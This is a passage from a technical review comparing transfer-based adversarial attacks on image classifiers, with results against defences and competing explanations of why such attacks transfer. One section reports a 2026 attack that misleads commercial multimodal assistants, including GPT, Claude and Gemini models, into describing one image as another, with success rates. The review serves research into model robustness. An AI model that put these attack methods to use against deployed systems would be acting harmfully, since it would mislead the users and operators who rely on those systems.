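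Tests at ten iterations may therefore understate attacks such as the plain version of SSA from 2022. The benchmark runs SSA and SIA with momentum, so it is less likely to understate them. The 2021 experiment suggests that both might still gain from more iterations on undefended victims, but the benchmark didn't test more than ten for untargeted attacks.

Zheng and colleagues compared SSA and SIA under very different conditions, using five surrogates at once, 200 iterations and a perturbation budget of only 4. SSA averaged 63.4% on normally trained convolutional networks and 32.6% on transformers and related networks. SIA averaged 82.9% and 49.2%, higher than the 80.3% and 42.6% of Zheng and colleagues' own attack. SIA therefore led SSA by 19.5 and 16.6 points, several times its lead in the benchmark.

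The small budget may explain this, since SSA also did badly in an earlier test with ε = 1, but the number of iterations and the choice of surrogates changed too. SIA beats SSA on normally trained victims in both comparisons, though the margin depends heavily on the settings.

Tuning the baseline can matter as much as changing the attack. In *Bag of Tricks*, the average success rate at the usual settings was 36.1% for I-FGSM and 55.6% for MI-FGSM, a gap of almost 20 points. With the best settings for each, the averages were 51.6% and 56.7%, a gap of about 5 points. *Bag of Tricks* also tested five attacks on Google's image-recognition service, with 100 images each. Adjusting the usual settings raised their average success rate by 11.6 points from 23.6%.

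### An earlier test with one copy per step

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, had already tried to remove the effect of copies. Their benchmark, TA-Bench, covers more than 30 attacks and 25 models. It gives each input transformation one copy per step, so none gains an advantage from averaging over several copies. The perturbation budget is 8, half the usual 16, and each attack runs for 100 iterations with a step size of 1.

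Li and colleagues used ten models, including convolutional networks and transformers, to find the best combination of transformations and momentum. Each served as the surrogate in turn, with the others as victims. They tested 5,000 images that every victim classified correctly and measured the victims' remaining accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

The best combination reduced the victim models' accuracy to 42.42%. It added noise to the image, randomly dropped patches of the perturbation, resized the image as in DIM, shifted it, and used a variant of momentum. Ordinary MI-FGSM momentum worked almost as well, at 42.46%. Adding SIM's brightness scaling weakened the attack slightly, to 43.12%, and adding Admix weakened it more, to 44.11%.

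In their own papers, SIM and Admix improved on earlier attacks, with SIM averaging over 5 copies and Admix over 15. Li and colleagues found that brightness scaling added nothing to an already strong combination. This suggests that some of the earlier improvement came from the averaging, or that other transformations can supply the same benefit. Brightness scaling may still help in other settings.

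TA-Bench didn't test SSA or SIA, but its result raises the same doubt about them because both average over 20 copies. The doubt seems stronger for SSA because its mask mostly changes brightness and other coarse patterns, and brightness scaling was one of the two additions that failed, whereas SIA includes shifts, resizing, noise and dropout, which resemble the parts of the best combination.

A single copy per step would be a harsh test for SSA and SIA, but running more steps would partly make up for it. With a decay factor of 1, momentum sums the gradients from all steps, so 100 steps with one copy each also average over 100 random transformations. Comparing 200 steps of one copy with ten steps of 20 copies would show whether the attacks need many copies at each step or just many gradients overall.

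Li and colleagues also applied each victim classifier's own preprocessing to the adversarial examples, a step missing from most earlier tests. Deployed classifiers usually resize and crop an image before classifying it, which can disturb the perturbation. For ResNet-50, they enlarged each example to 256 pixels square and kept the central 224. Using each victim's own preprocessing raised average accuracy against I-FGSM examples from 86.16% to 87.79%. Skipping this step therefore makes classifiers look slightly more vulnerable than they are.

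### Saved files and pretrained weights

Many studies test adversarial examples as arrays of fractional numbers, but an attacker usually has to send an image file. Wang and colleagues recommend saving each example as a PNG or JPG before testing it. A standard PNG stores whole numbers, so if three steps of 1.6 have raised a pixel by 4.8, the saved change is 5, or 4 if the software drops the fraction.

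Saving an image as a PNG only removes fractions from the pixel values, while JPG compression also discards fine detail and should weaken high-frequency perturbations most. A study therefore needs to name the format it used, especially when it compares attacks that perturb different frequency bands.

The choice of pretrained weights also affects the comparison. Torchvision, a widely used library of image models, has released new ResNet weights. Wang and colleagues report that the new weights, trained with stronger data augmentation, make the networks more robust than the old ones did, and recommend using them. Two studies that test ResNet-50 may therefore have used different weights, so a success rate copied from an older paper isn't a safe baseline for a new attack.

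## Against which models and defences do the gains hold?

In Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, SIA averages 81.0% on the seven undefended models and SSA 75.6%, but SSA leads on the five defences, 53.1% to 51.7%. The gap is larger on some individual defences, and SIA is ahead on one of these.

### The five defences

Shaar and colleagues test their latent attack against the same five kinds of defence:

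- Adversarial training (AT) trains the classifier on adversarial examples. The benchmark follows Wong, Rice and Kolter's *Fast is better than free* (2020), which makes each training example with one FGSM step from a random starting point.
- The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) cleans the image before classification. Its training rewards it when the classifier responds to the cleaned image as it would to the original, even if the pixels differ.
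- Randomised smoothing (RS) takes a vote among the classifier's answers to many noisy copies of the image.
- The neural representation purifier (NRP) also cleans the image. It learns, without labels, to bring the deep features of a perturbed image back to those of the clean one.
- DiffPure adds some noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures. Ideally, the perturbation disappears with the noise. This is slow: *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation* (2025) lists 289 seconds per batch of ImageNet images for DiffPure and 1.8 for NRP.

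The table gives the benchmark's success rates in per cent.

| Defence | I-FGSM | TIM | SSA | MFI | SIA | DeCoWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 39.7 | 41.7 | 46.0 | 49.4 | 44.0 | 50.5 |
| RS | 26.2 | 32.5 | 36.5 | 44.7 | 32.1 | 43.1 |
| DiffPure | 8.7 | 32.3 | 35.0 | 46.5 | 27.8 | 41.3 |
| HGD | 5.9 | 25.4 | 72.9 | 74.9 | 79.5 | 90.1 |
| NRP | 42.3 | 56.6 | 75.3 | 72.1 | 74.9 | 77.5 |

Frequency methods have no clear advantage over spatial ones against adversarial training, randomised smoothing and DiffPure. SSA beats SIA on all three, and MFI, which borrows high frequencies from other images, beats both. But DeCoWA, which bends the image, also beats SSA on all three, as does GRA (49.7%, 43.1% and 41.3%), which only averages gradients over nearby images in pixel space.

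Noise may explain more of the attacks' success against randomised smoothing and DiffPure than frequency does. Both defences add noise to their input, so a perturbation has to survive that noise. MFI adds noise twice as strong as SSA's to every copy, while SIA adds noise to only about one block in ten. MFI is also the most successful against the two defences, followed by SSA and then SIA. Running SSA without its frequency mask, at both its own noise strength and MFI's, would show how much the mask adds.

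Smoothness seems to matter too. TIM, which blurs the gradient, outperforms SIA slightly against randomised smoothing and clearly against DiffPure, using a twentieth of the gradient evaluations.

HGD stops nearly all of I-FGSM's examples but gives little protection against SIA, which succeeds 79.5% of the time, close to its average on undefended networks. The denoiser may have learned to remove only perturbations like those in its training data. NRP is weak even against I-FGSM, which succeeds 42.3% of the time, more often than against any of the seven undefended networks.

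### Subtracting the errors on clean images

The figures for adversarial training are less impressive than they look, because plain I-FGSM already scores 39.7%. That rate includes mistakes the network would make without an attack, and adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on clean photographs.

Wang and colleagues don't list the network's error on clean images, so it has to come from other papers. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports 60.2% accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, an error of 39.8%. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) retrains a ResNet-50 with Wong and colleagues' method and reports 67.8% accuracy, an error of 32.2%. Both papers tested comparable networks rather than the benchmark's own, and used a different set of photographs.

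The benchmark provides a tighter estimate of the clean error. The lowest success rate in its untargeted tables for this network is 38.4%, from a weak generator-based attack called ADA. An attack made on another network is unlikely to correct many of this network's mistakes, so the clean error is probably not much above 38.4%. It is probably not far below that either, because a clean error of 32.2% would mean that I-FGSM fools this adversarially trained network on 11% of the images it gets right, while I-FGSM's total success rate on an ordinary ViT is only 7.5%.

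The next table subtracts 38.4 percentage points from each success rate. Its last column divides the result by the 61.6% of images that the network would then classify correctly, assuming that it still gets the others wrong.

| Attack | Listed rate (%) | Minus clean error (points) | Correct answers overturned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 1.3 | 2 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6 | 2.2 | 4 |
| SIA | 44.0 | 5.6 | 9 |
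| SSA | 46.0 | 7.6 | 12 |
| MFI | 49.4 | 11.0 | 18 |
| DeCoWA | 50.5 | 12.1 | 20 |

SSA still leads SIA by 2 points, but neither attack makes the network misclassify more than about one in eight of the images it had classified correctly. Wong and colleagues report that their ImageNet classifier keeps 43% accuracy against an attacker with full access and a budget of only 2. Its 57% error rate is higher than the rate SSA causes on the benchmark's network with eight times the budget.

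The results against randomised smoothing need a similar correction. I-FGSM has the lowest success rate against this defence, at 26.2%. Compared with that baseline, SSA gains 10 points, SIA 6 and MFI 18.5.

Reporting clean error next to attack success would avoid the guesswork. *NatADiff* (2025), which presents a diffusion-based attack, reports both for nine classifiers. The two adversarially trained classifiers misclassify only 3.0% and 5.8% of clean images, and PGD examples made on a ResNet-50 raise those figures to 4.9% and 8.1%. The attack itself seems to have added only one or two points both here and in the benchmark's 39.7% for I-FGSM, although the lower totals make these two networks look far more robust.

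Some attacks do succeed against these defences. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of the training data more closely, and does not transform the input image. In the benchmark, it scores 70.8% on the adversarially trained network, 85.7% on randomised smoothing and 75.3% on DiffPure. Against these defences, changing the surrogate has so far worked much better than the image transformations in SSA and SIA.

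### Why the 2022 success rates were so high

Long and colleagues report a higher average success rate, 95.4% against nine defences. This is partly because they used four surrogates and combined attacks, but the defences were also easier to beat.

Three of the nine were Inception-type networks trained on adversarial examples that came partly from other networks. Such networks keep nearly all their accuracy on clean images, so poor clean accuracy doesn't explain their high error rates under attack. Long and colleagues' combined attack fooled them between 95.2% and 96.7% of the time. The benchmark's adversarially trained network, by contrast, loses a good deal of accuracy on clean images but changes few of its answers under attack.

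Randomised smoothing, HGD and NRP appear in both studies, so their results can be compared more closely. The 2022 column gives results for SSA combined with DIM, TIM and momentum, using ResNet-152 as the only surrogate. The 2026 column gives results for SSA with momentum alone, using ResNet-50.

| Defence | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HGD | 85.3 | 72.9 |
| RS | 80.9 | 36.5 |
| NRP | 66.1 | 75.3 |

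Success rates against HGD and NRP changed by about 10 points each, in opposite directions, while the rate against randomised smoothing fell by 44. The extra methods can't explain that fall. In the 2022 experiment, the combination without SSA already succeeded 61.2% of the time against randomised smoothing, while in the benchmark DIM and TIM score 28.8% and 32.5%. The smoothed classifiers must have differed, perhaps in the amount of noise or in their error on clean images, which neither study lists. A success rate against "randomised smoothing" therefore means little without the details of the classifier.

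On CIFAR-10, *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation* finds that older defences that need little computation, such as JPEG compression, blurring, and random resizing and padding, perform poorly against transferable examples and reduce accuracy on clean images. NRP also fails on CIFAR-10, possibly because it was trained on much larger images.

### From convolutional networks to transformers and back

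Adversarial examples made on a convolutional network transfer less well to transformers than to other convolutional networks. With ResNet-50 as the source model, MI-FGSM has an average success rate of 49.6% on the benchmark's three other convolutional networks and 22.8% on its four transformers. SSA raises these figures to 86.1% and 67.8%, and SIA raises them to 90.0% and 74.2%. Both methods help more on transformers, but a gap of 16 to 18 points remains.

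SIA beats SSA by 8 to 10 percentage points on PiT, Visformer and Swin, but on ViT, the hardest of the four transformers to attack, SSA scores 50.7% and SIA 50.0%. SIA's largest lead is on Visformer, which builds convolutions into a transformer.

*Enhancing Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers through Gradient Normalization Scaling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the opposite direction, with four transformers as surrogates. With ViT-B/16, SSA averaged 72.5% on seven other transformers and 59.1% on four convolutional networks. With Visformer, a hybrid, it averaged 73.6% and 75.9%, so the gap disappeared. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's type may do better with a hybrid surrogate than with either pure type, though four surrogates are too few to be sure.

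Zhu and colleagues did not include SIA in their comparison. The evidence that SIA transfers from transformers to convolutional networks comes mostly from the 2023 SIA paper, which used several transformers as surrogates at once. The 2026 benchmark uses ViT as a surrogate only for attacks designed for transformers. The best of these, LL2S, randomises parts of the transformer's attention layers and has an average success rate of 84.3% on the four convolutional networks.

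### High frequencies on transformer surrogates

Zhu and colleagues' own attack, GNS-HFA, combines two changes. Gradient normalisation scaling (GNS) shrinks small gradients inside the transformer, because the team found that removing small ones improved transfer more than removing extreme ones. High-frequency adaptation (HFA) modifies SSA's copies, because plots suggested that a transformer, CaiT-S/24, responds to higher frequencies than a ResNet-101.

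HFA adds noise and a random factor for each DCT coefficient, much as SSA does, then multiplies the coefficients by a fixed mask:

Mᵢⱼ = (W + i)(H + j) / (4WH)

W and H are the image's width and height, and i and j are the horizontal and vertical frequency. The factor is 1/4 at the average term, where i and j are both 0, and rises to about 1 at the highest frequencies. The copies keep their finest texture but lose much of their large shapes and three quarters of their average brightness, so a mean pixel value of 120 typically falls to 30.

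The name HFA is slightly misleading because the attack also darkens the image, as SIM does with its copy at a quarter of the brightness. The mask also doesn't directly push the perturbation towards high frequencies, because the attack computes each gradient at the masked copy and doesn't pass it back through the mask.

The table averages Zhu and colleagues' results over the four surrogates, leaving out each surrogate's result on itself. TGR is an earlier attack for transformers that removes extreme gradients.

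| Attack | Other transformers | Convolutional networks | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 50.0 | 36.8 | 21.7 |
| TGR | 78.0 | 65.0 | 41.7 |
| SSA | 73.6 | 67.6 | 60.7 |
| GNS-HFA | 89.1 | 80.2 | 68.9 |

GNS-HFA is the strongest attack. Its reported gains of 33.54% on transformers and 42.05% on convolutional networks are averages over nine baselines, including PGD and other attacks that barely transfer. Its gains over SSA are 13.9 points on transformers and 10.7 points on convolutional networks.

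SSA beats TGR on convolutional victims and leads it by 19 points on the three adversarially trained ones. This is better than Zhu and colleagues suggest in their introduction, where they write that attacks designed for convolutional networks perform poorly on transformers. The three adversarially trained victims are older networks of the kind Long and colleagues attacked, so SSA's lead may not carry over to a more robust network.

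It isn't clear how much of GNS-HFA's success comes from high frequencies. The ablations in the main text vary the gradient threshold, the number of copies and the budget, but none removes HFA. Running GNS with SSA's ordinary mask would separate the effect of GNS from that of HFA, and running it with copies that are only darker would test whether texture matters.

### Targeted attacks

A targeted attack succeeds only if the victim predicts one specific label out of 1,000, so the victim's errors on clean images almost never count as successes. This makes the difference between defences much clearer.

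Wang and colleagues' targeted tests include BSR, DeCoWA and L2T, but not SSA, MFI or SIA. Average success rates over all thirteen models are 23.6% for BSR, 23.8% for DeCoWA and 56.6% for L2T. These averages include the surrogate, on which all three attacks have a 100% success rate. The table leaves out the surrogate and adds Everywhere, an attack designed for targeted use.

| Attack | Seven undefended victims | HGD | NRP | DiffPure | AT | RS |
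|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeCoWA | 25.9 | 27.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| BSR | 27.0 | 17.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Everywhere | 54.0 | 56.3 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| L2T | 77.6 | 86.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

L2T succeeds with about two images in 1,000 against the adversarially trained network and with none against randomised smoothing. Guessing would succeed with about one in 1,000. L2T matches or beats Everywhere in every column of Wang and colleagues' table, although they call Everywhere the state of the art.

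These results also show that moving or bending parts of the image isn't enough for targeted transfer. BSR and DeCoWA fool the undefended models more than 80% of the time when any wrong label counts, but only about a quarter of the time when the attack must produce a specific wrong label.

The table omits OPS because its published results are hard to believe. OPS scores 45.2% on the adversarially trained network, where no other targeted attack exceeds 0.3%, and 36.3% on randomised smoothing, but only 23.7% on the undefended victims, which are normally much easier to attack. The two defence figures are close to SSA's untargeted rates of 46.0% and 36.5%, so the test may have counted any wrong label as a success on those models. Wang and colleagues don't comment on the OPS results, which don't fit their conclusion that every targeted attack has limited effect on defences.

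### Multimodal models

Large language models that accept images are a further test because they describe a picture in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, from May 2026, introduces FRA-Attack, which tries to make a model describe one picture as if it were another. The attacked model describes both the altered image and the target image, and a separate model, GPT-4o, scores how similar the descriptions are, with a score above 0.5 counting as a success. This criterion is looser than matching one label out of 1,000, so the success rates aren't comparable with those in the benchmark.

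The study covers 15 models from seven companies. These are the success rates, in per cent, for the six commercial models in their standard versions. M-Attack-V2 is the strongest earlier attack, and SSA-CWA combines SSA with a method for attacking several surrogates.

| Victim | SSA-CWA | M-Attack-V2 | FRA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 41.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 37.9 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0 | 64.5 | 76.8 |
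| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 62.9 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0 | 47.5 | 50.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0 | 65.9 | 67.4 |

Letting the models reason before answering made little difference. FRA-Attack scored 46.1%, 74.0% and 51.0% on the reasoning versions of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On the six open models, its scores ranged from 28.0% on Gemma-3-27B to 87.1% on GLM-4.6V.

SSA's randomised copies evidently aren't enough for this task. SSA-CWA was tested on only 100 image pairs, but it scored at most 1% on eleven of the twelve victim models. It scored 14% on Gemma, where three other weak attacks scored between 9% and 16%. Gemma's descriptions may be similar enough to pass the judge by chance.

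FRA-Attack uses frequency in two other ways. One term compares the high-frequency part of the internal features of the altered and target images. Here "high-frequency" refers to rapid changes along the sequence of image patches, not to fine texture in the pixels. The other term reduces the high frequencies in the pixel gradient. An ablation removed each in turn:

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
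|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 44.5 | 76.8 | 50.8 |
| Without the gradient term | 39.0 | 72.7 | 53.1 |
| Without the feature term | 38.7 | 74.0 | 48.1 |

The feature term helps on all three models, by 3 to 6 points. The gradient term helps on two and seems to hurt slightly on Gemini, although a difference of 2.3 points on 1,000 pairs could be chance. The paper calls the Gemini result a marginal gain, but its figures show a drop. It does not test a version with both terms removed, so their combined contribution is unknown.

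The number of surrogates and the use of momentum matter far more. With one surrogate instead of three, FRA-Attack fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude and 14% on Gemini. Dropping momentum reduced the average over the same three models from 60% to 38%. The comparison with M-Attack-V2 may also favour FRA-Attack, because M-Attack-V2 was run without the part that gathers additional target images.

### Where each family leads

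The table compares the better of SSA and MFI with the best of SIA, BSR and DeCoWA. The figures are untargeted success rates from the 2026 benchmark, in per cent, except in the last two rows. Gaps of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

| Victim | Frequency | Structural | Which leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended convolutional networks | 86.1 | 96.9 | Structural |
| Undefended transformers | 67.8 | 77.1 | Structural |
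| HGD | 74.9 | 90.1 | Structural |
| NRP | 75.3 | 77.5 | Roughly level |
| Randomised smoothing | 44.7 | 43.1 | Roughly level; SSA beats SIA |
| DiffPure | 46.5 | 41.3 | Frequency, perhaps because of added noise |
| Adversarial training | 49.4 | 50.5 | Neither helps much, given a clean error near 38 |
| Targeted, against AT or RS | Not tested | 0.1 at most | Neither |
| Commercial multimodal models | SSA-CWA 0; FRA-Attack 44.5 to 76.8 | Not tested | Frequency terms help modestly |

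## Why do these transformations help?

SSA and SIA alter an image in very different ways, yet their averages in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark differ by only 2.4 points. Long and colleagues explained SSA by differences between networks' spectrum saliency maps, while the SIA paper attributes SIA's success to the diversity of the copies. Researchers have also suggested more general explanations that may cover both attacks, namely that the copies act as an ensemble of models, that transfer is a form of generalisation, and that averaging leads the perturbation to a flat region of the loss.

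### Ensembles and generalisation

On the ensemble account, an adversarial example transfers because it has already fooled many altered surrogates f(T(x)), one for each transformed copy. A transformation should therefore work best when it makes these surrogates differ from one another in the ways that real networks do.

For ensembles of separately trained networks, *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) defines two quantities, here written with the loss J:

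L_P(x′) = E[ J(f(x′), y) ], averaged over all the models that the attacker might face

L_E(x′) = (1/N) · Σᵢ J(fᵢ(x′), y), averaged over the attacker's N surrogates

The attacker wants a high L_P but can only raise L_E, so transfer depends on how closely the second tracks the first.

The generalisation account uses the analogy with training, in which models take the place of data. Guo and colleagues based OPS on this analogy. If it holds, extra samples should bring diminishing returns, and samples that don't resemble the victim models should bring no benefit.

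Guo and colleagues justify sampling around the surrogate by arguing that the victim is close to it. They measure the distance between two networks as the difference between their average losses on clean images, which is small whenever both classify well. But two networks with the same average loss have a distance of zero even if one fails on dogs and the other on cars, so a small distance doesn't imply that the networks share adversarial weaknesses.

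Guo and colleagues' experiments fit the predictions better. With ResNet-18 as surrogate and ViT as victim, success rose with the number of noise patterns and the number of transformation chains, and levelled off at around 20 of each. For the same amount of computation, raising either number helped about equally. On 3D point clouds, adding noise patterns helped more than adding transformations, which they attribute to their transformations being too alike. Against one point-cloud network, Point-PN, the attack became less successful as it used more samples. Point-PN's design is very different from the others', so the samples may have been drawn from a population of models that doesn't represent it.

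### A sharp peak and a broad one

The flatness account concerns the shape of the loss around the finished example. Suppose the surrogate's loss has two peaks along one direction u. Near u = 2 the loss is 10 − 40(u − 2)², a high, narrow peak, and near u = −2 it is 8 − 2(u + 2)², a lower, broader one. The victim's loss follows the same curve, shifted by 0.5.

| Peak | Loss on surrogate | Loss on victim | Average over shifts of up to 0.5 either way |
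|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 10 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Broad | 8 | 7.5 | 7.8 |

An attack that maximises only the surrogate's loss selects the sharp peak, and its example fails completely on the victim. Averaging gradients over randomly shifted points gives the slope of the averaged loss curve, on which the broad peak is higher. The attack can therefore favour the broad peak without any information about the victim.

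Adding noise to an image has the same effect as shifting the model's loss function the opposite way, so testing a noisy copy is equivalent to testing the original image on a shifted model. For plain noise, averaging over an ensemble of shifted models is therefore the same as averaging the loss over a neighbourhood of the image, which is the average used in the flatness explanation. The ensemble and flatness explanations differ for transformations such as resizing, which can change many pixel values by far more than the width of any neighbourhood one would call flat.

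The example also assumes that a change of model acts like a small shift. Real networks' loss surfaces may differ in other ways, and a broad peak on one network may not exist on another.

### Seeking flatness without transforming the image

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, built an attack called PGN (penalising gradient norm) on this idea. Gradients are small where the loss is flat, so PGN aims to maximise

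J(x′, y) − λ · max ‖∇J(x″, y)‖₂

where the maximum covers all points x″ within a distance ζ of the adversarial example x′, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As a first test, they added the penalty to existing attacks, estimating it at one random neighbour. Average success on other models rose by 5.3% for I-FGSM and 7.2% for MI-FGSM.

The full attack also averages gradients over random noise. At each iteration, it samples 20 random neighbours of the current image, changing pixels by up to 48, three times the usual budget. It computes the gradient at each neighbour, takes a small step against that gradient, computes a second gradient there, and averages all 40. Ten iterations need 400 gradient evaluations, twice as many as SSA or SIA.

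MEF (maximin expected flatness) is cheaper. Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, introduced it under the name NCS. It aims to maximise

E(J) − λ · σ(J)

where E(J) is the average loss over 20 random neighbours and σ(J) is the standard deviation. Before computing each gradient, it moves the neighbour by up to 2.4 per pixel in an attempt to find a worse case for the attack. It estimates the direction of this move from earlier gradients, so ten iterations need only 200 evaluations. The published λ is about 0.0006 for pixel values between 0 and 1. At that weight the deviation term hardly counts, so most of the benefit probably comes from the averaging and the worse-case neighbours.

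The benchmark includes both attacks, along with two others that seek flatness. RAP raises the lowest loss it can find near the example, and GNP penalises the gradient norm. The figures are success rates in per cent, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | Seven undefended victims | Five defences | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNP | 42.7 | 33.6 | 43.6 |
| RAP | 58.4 | 37.6 | 53.6 |
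| PGN | 75.7 | 57.8 | 70.6 |
| MEF | 86.7 | 60.3 | 77.5 |
| SSA | 75.6 | 53.1 | 68.7 |
| SIA | 81.0 | 51.7 | 71.1 |

PGN and MEF don't rescale frequencies or change blocks, yet PGN does about as well as SSA and SIA, and MEF does clearly better. An attack therefore doesn't need a special frequency or structural effect to reach these averages. This doesn't prove that SSA and SIA also work by finding flat regions, since different mechanisms can produce similar scores.

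The result also depends on the surrogate. In Guo and colleagues' tests with ResNet-18, SIA averaged 75.9% on seven undefended victims, compared with 71.1% for MEF's original version and 62.0% for PGN. On their eight defended victims, SIA averaged 65.4%, MEF 59.4% and PGN 53.7%. Block transformations seem to provide an additional benefit in that setting.

### Is it the flatness or the noise?

GNP and PGN both penalise the gradient norm, but PGN scores 27 points higher. GNP scores only 5 points higher than MI-FGSM, a gain similar to the one in Ge and colleagues' first test. Most of PGN's advantage therefore seems to come from averaging over widely scattered noisy copies rather than from the penalty.

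The penalty still appears to contribute. PGN gives its second gradient a weight δ, and at δ = 0 the attack only averages gradients over noisy copies. Ge and colleagues found that transfer improved as δ rose to 0.5. A fairer baseline than δ = 0 alone would use the computation for the second gradients to average over 20 more noisy copies.

Ge and colleagues state their assumption for a small neighbourhood, but large amounts of noise worked best. Success on normally trained victim models peaked when the noise radius reached 48 per pixel, and success on adversarially trained ones was still rising at that radius. Most of these noisy images lie outside the region allowed for the finished example, so the useful property may be resistance to large disturbances rather than flatness close to the example.

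Ge and colleagues also combined PGN with several input transformations, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The table shows their results, averaged over three normally trained and three adversarially trained victim models.

| Transformation | Without PGN | With PGN |
|---|---|---|
| None (MI-FGSM) | 33.6 | 72.8 |
| TIM | 37.9 | 78.0 |
| DIM | 47.0 | 81.4 |
| SIM | 50.0 | 79.8 |
| Admix | 55.2 | 80.9 |
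| SSA | 66.7 | 74.4 |

SSA is the best of these transformations without PGN but the worst with it, adding only 1.6 points to PGN while DIM's resizing and padding add 8.6. The simplest explanation is that SSA and PGN have much the same effect, which is plausible because SSA also averages over noisy copies. Resizing seems to help in a different way. If these transformations helped only by averaging over noise to reach a flat region, resizing should also have added little to PGN.

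SSA's gain may also be small because the combined attack applies SSA's noise and random mask on top of PGN's stronger noise, which may distort the copies too much. Repeating the combination with weaker noise would show whether the two methods really overlap.

### When flatness deceives

An attack can only check flatness at the points it samples. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, argue that RAP and PGN can settle in places that look flat but have sharp changes in the loss nearby. If the loss is high throughout a neighbourhood except for a narrow drop covering a twentieth of it, twenty random samples will all miss the drop about 36% of the time. When they do, the attack treats the region as flat.

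Zhang and colleagues distinguish two measures of flatness, both of which are lower in flatter regions. Zeroth-order flatness is the largest drop in attack strength between the adversarial example and any point within radius ξ of it. First-order flatness is ξ times the largest gradient norm in the same neighbourhood. RAP targets the zeroth-order measure and PGN the first-order one, while Zhang and colleagues' attack minimises a weighted sum of the two. They report that it beats six earlier attacks and reaches flatter regions.

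With Euclidean distance, however, the first-order measure is never smaller than the zeroth-order one, because the loss can't change by more than the distance times the steepest slope. If the true first-order value is low, the loss can't drop sharply within the same radius. Deceptive flatness therefore comes from estimating the maximum with too few samples, or from drops outside the radius. This criticism is about how attacks measure flatness, so flat regions may still transfer better.

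### A bound that combines flatness and diversity

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical explanation for the link between flatness and transfer. Zheng and colleagues offer one in their 2025 paper. They define the risk R as the average failure of an adversarial example over a distribution of models, so a low risk is good for the attacker. Their main theorem bounds the risk on the victims:

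R_victims(x′) ≤ R_sample(x′) + sharpness + D/c₁ + c₂r + C

- R_sample is the average failure on the K surrogates that the attacker actually uses.
- The sharpness is how much that failure can rise when the example moves by a distance of up to ρ.
- D measures how differently surrogates and victims respond to examples that work on the surrogates.
- r is an upper limit on the example's average failure over the whole surrogate distribution, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that must satisfy a condition linking them.
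- C allows for the finite number of surrogates.

The theorem assumes that the attacker draws the K surrogates independently from one distribution, and it holds with a chosen probability over that draw. The victims may come from a different distribution, which is why the theorem needs D.

This supports both explanations, because a flat region lowers the sharpness and a suitable set of surrogates can lower D. But D now accounts for most of the difficulty of transfer, and an attacker can't compute it for unknown victims. In the simplest version of the theorem, D is the largest difference between average failure on victims and on surrogates, over all examples that work on the surrogates. D is therefore at least as large as the transfer gap of the example in question, so this part of the bound is true almost by definition.

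C is also large when there are few surrogates. Its denominator contains K − 1, so with a single surrogate the bound is infinite. A failure rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative unless C is below 1. For a 224 × 224 image with ρ equal to the perturbation budget, that takes about 26,000 surrogates. A larger ρ reduces C but makes it harder to keep the sharpness low. The theorem is therefore more useful as a list of factors that might affect transfer than as a guarantee for a practical attack.

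Random transformations could provide the large K, since each copy is an independent draw from the distribution of altered surrogates. But all the copies share one set of parameters, so adding more reduces C without necessarily reducing D.

Zheng and colleagues class SSA and SIA as attempts to reduce the difference between surrogates and victims without controlling sharpness. They class RAP, PGN and MEF as controlling sharpness without trying to reduce that difference. This division does not fully fit SSA, which becomes plain averaging over noisy copies when its mask is switched off. Their own attack uses diverse surrogates and seeks flatness for each one, and both parts helped in their ablations. Yet SIA had higher averages than this attack in their tests with a budget of 4, so leaving out an explicit flatness term is not necessarily a disadvantage.

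### What the implicit-ensemble analysis measures

In the later version of their block stretch and shrink paper, Liu and colleagues treat each transformed copy as a member of an implicit ensemble. They examine whether two kinds of network respond similarly to the copies by comparing an early layer of ResNet-18 with an early block of ViT-B/16.

The two networks' features have different shapes, so Liu and colleagues compare distances between copies. For each network, they record how each transformation changes an image's early features, then compute the distance between these changes for every pair of copies. They rescale the distances to remove differences in the networks' overall response strength. The "gap" is the average difference between the two networks' distances, and a correlation shows whether the same copies are most alike in both networks.

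For example, suppose the distances among three copies are 1.0, 2.0 and 2.6 in ResNet-18 and 1.2, 2.0 and 2.2 in ViT. The differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.4, so the gap is 0.2. The correlation is 0.98, because the pairs that are closer together in one network are also closer together in the other.

Liu and colleagues report that FRO, which combines block stretching with a tilt, reduces the gap between the two networks. This is relevant to the ensemble account, which requires a surrogate to respond to the copies much as other networks do. But the analysis covers only one pair of networks and measures early features, not gradients or flatness. Two networks could represent the same copies as similar and still be vulnerable to different perturbations. Comparing the gap with transfer across many transformations and victims would show whether the gap predicts it.

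### An experiment to separate the explanations

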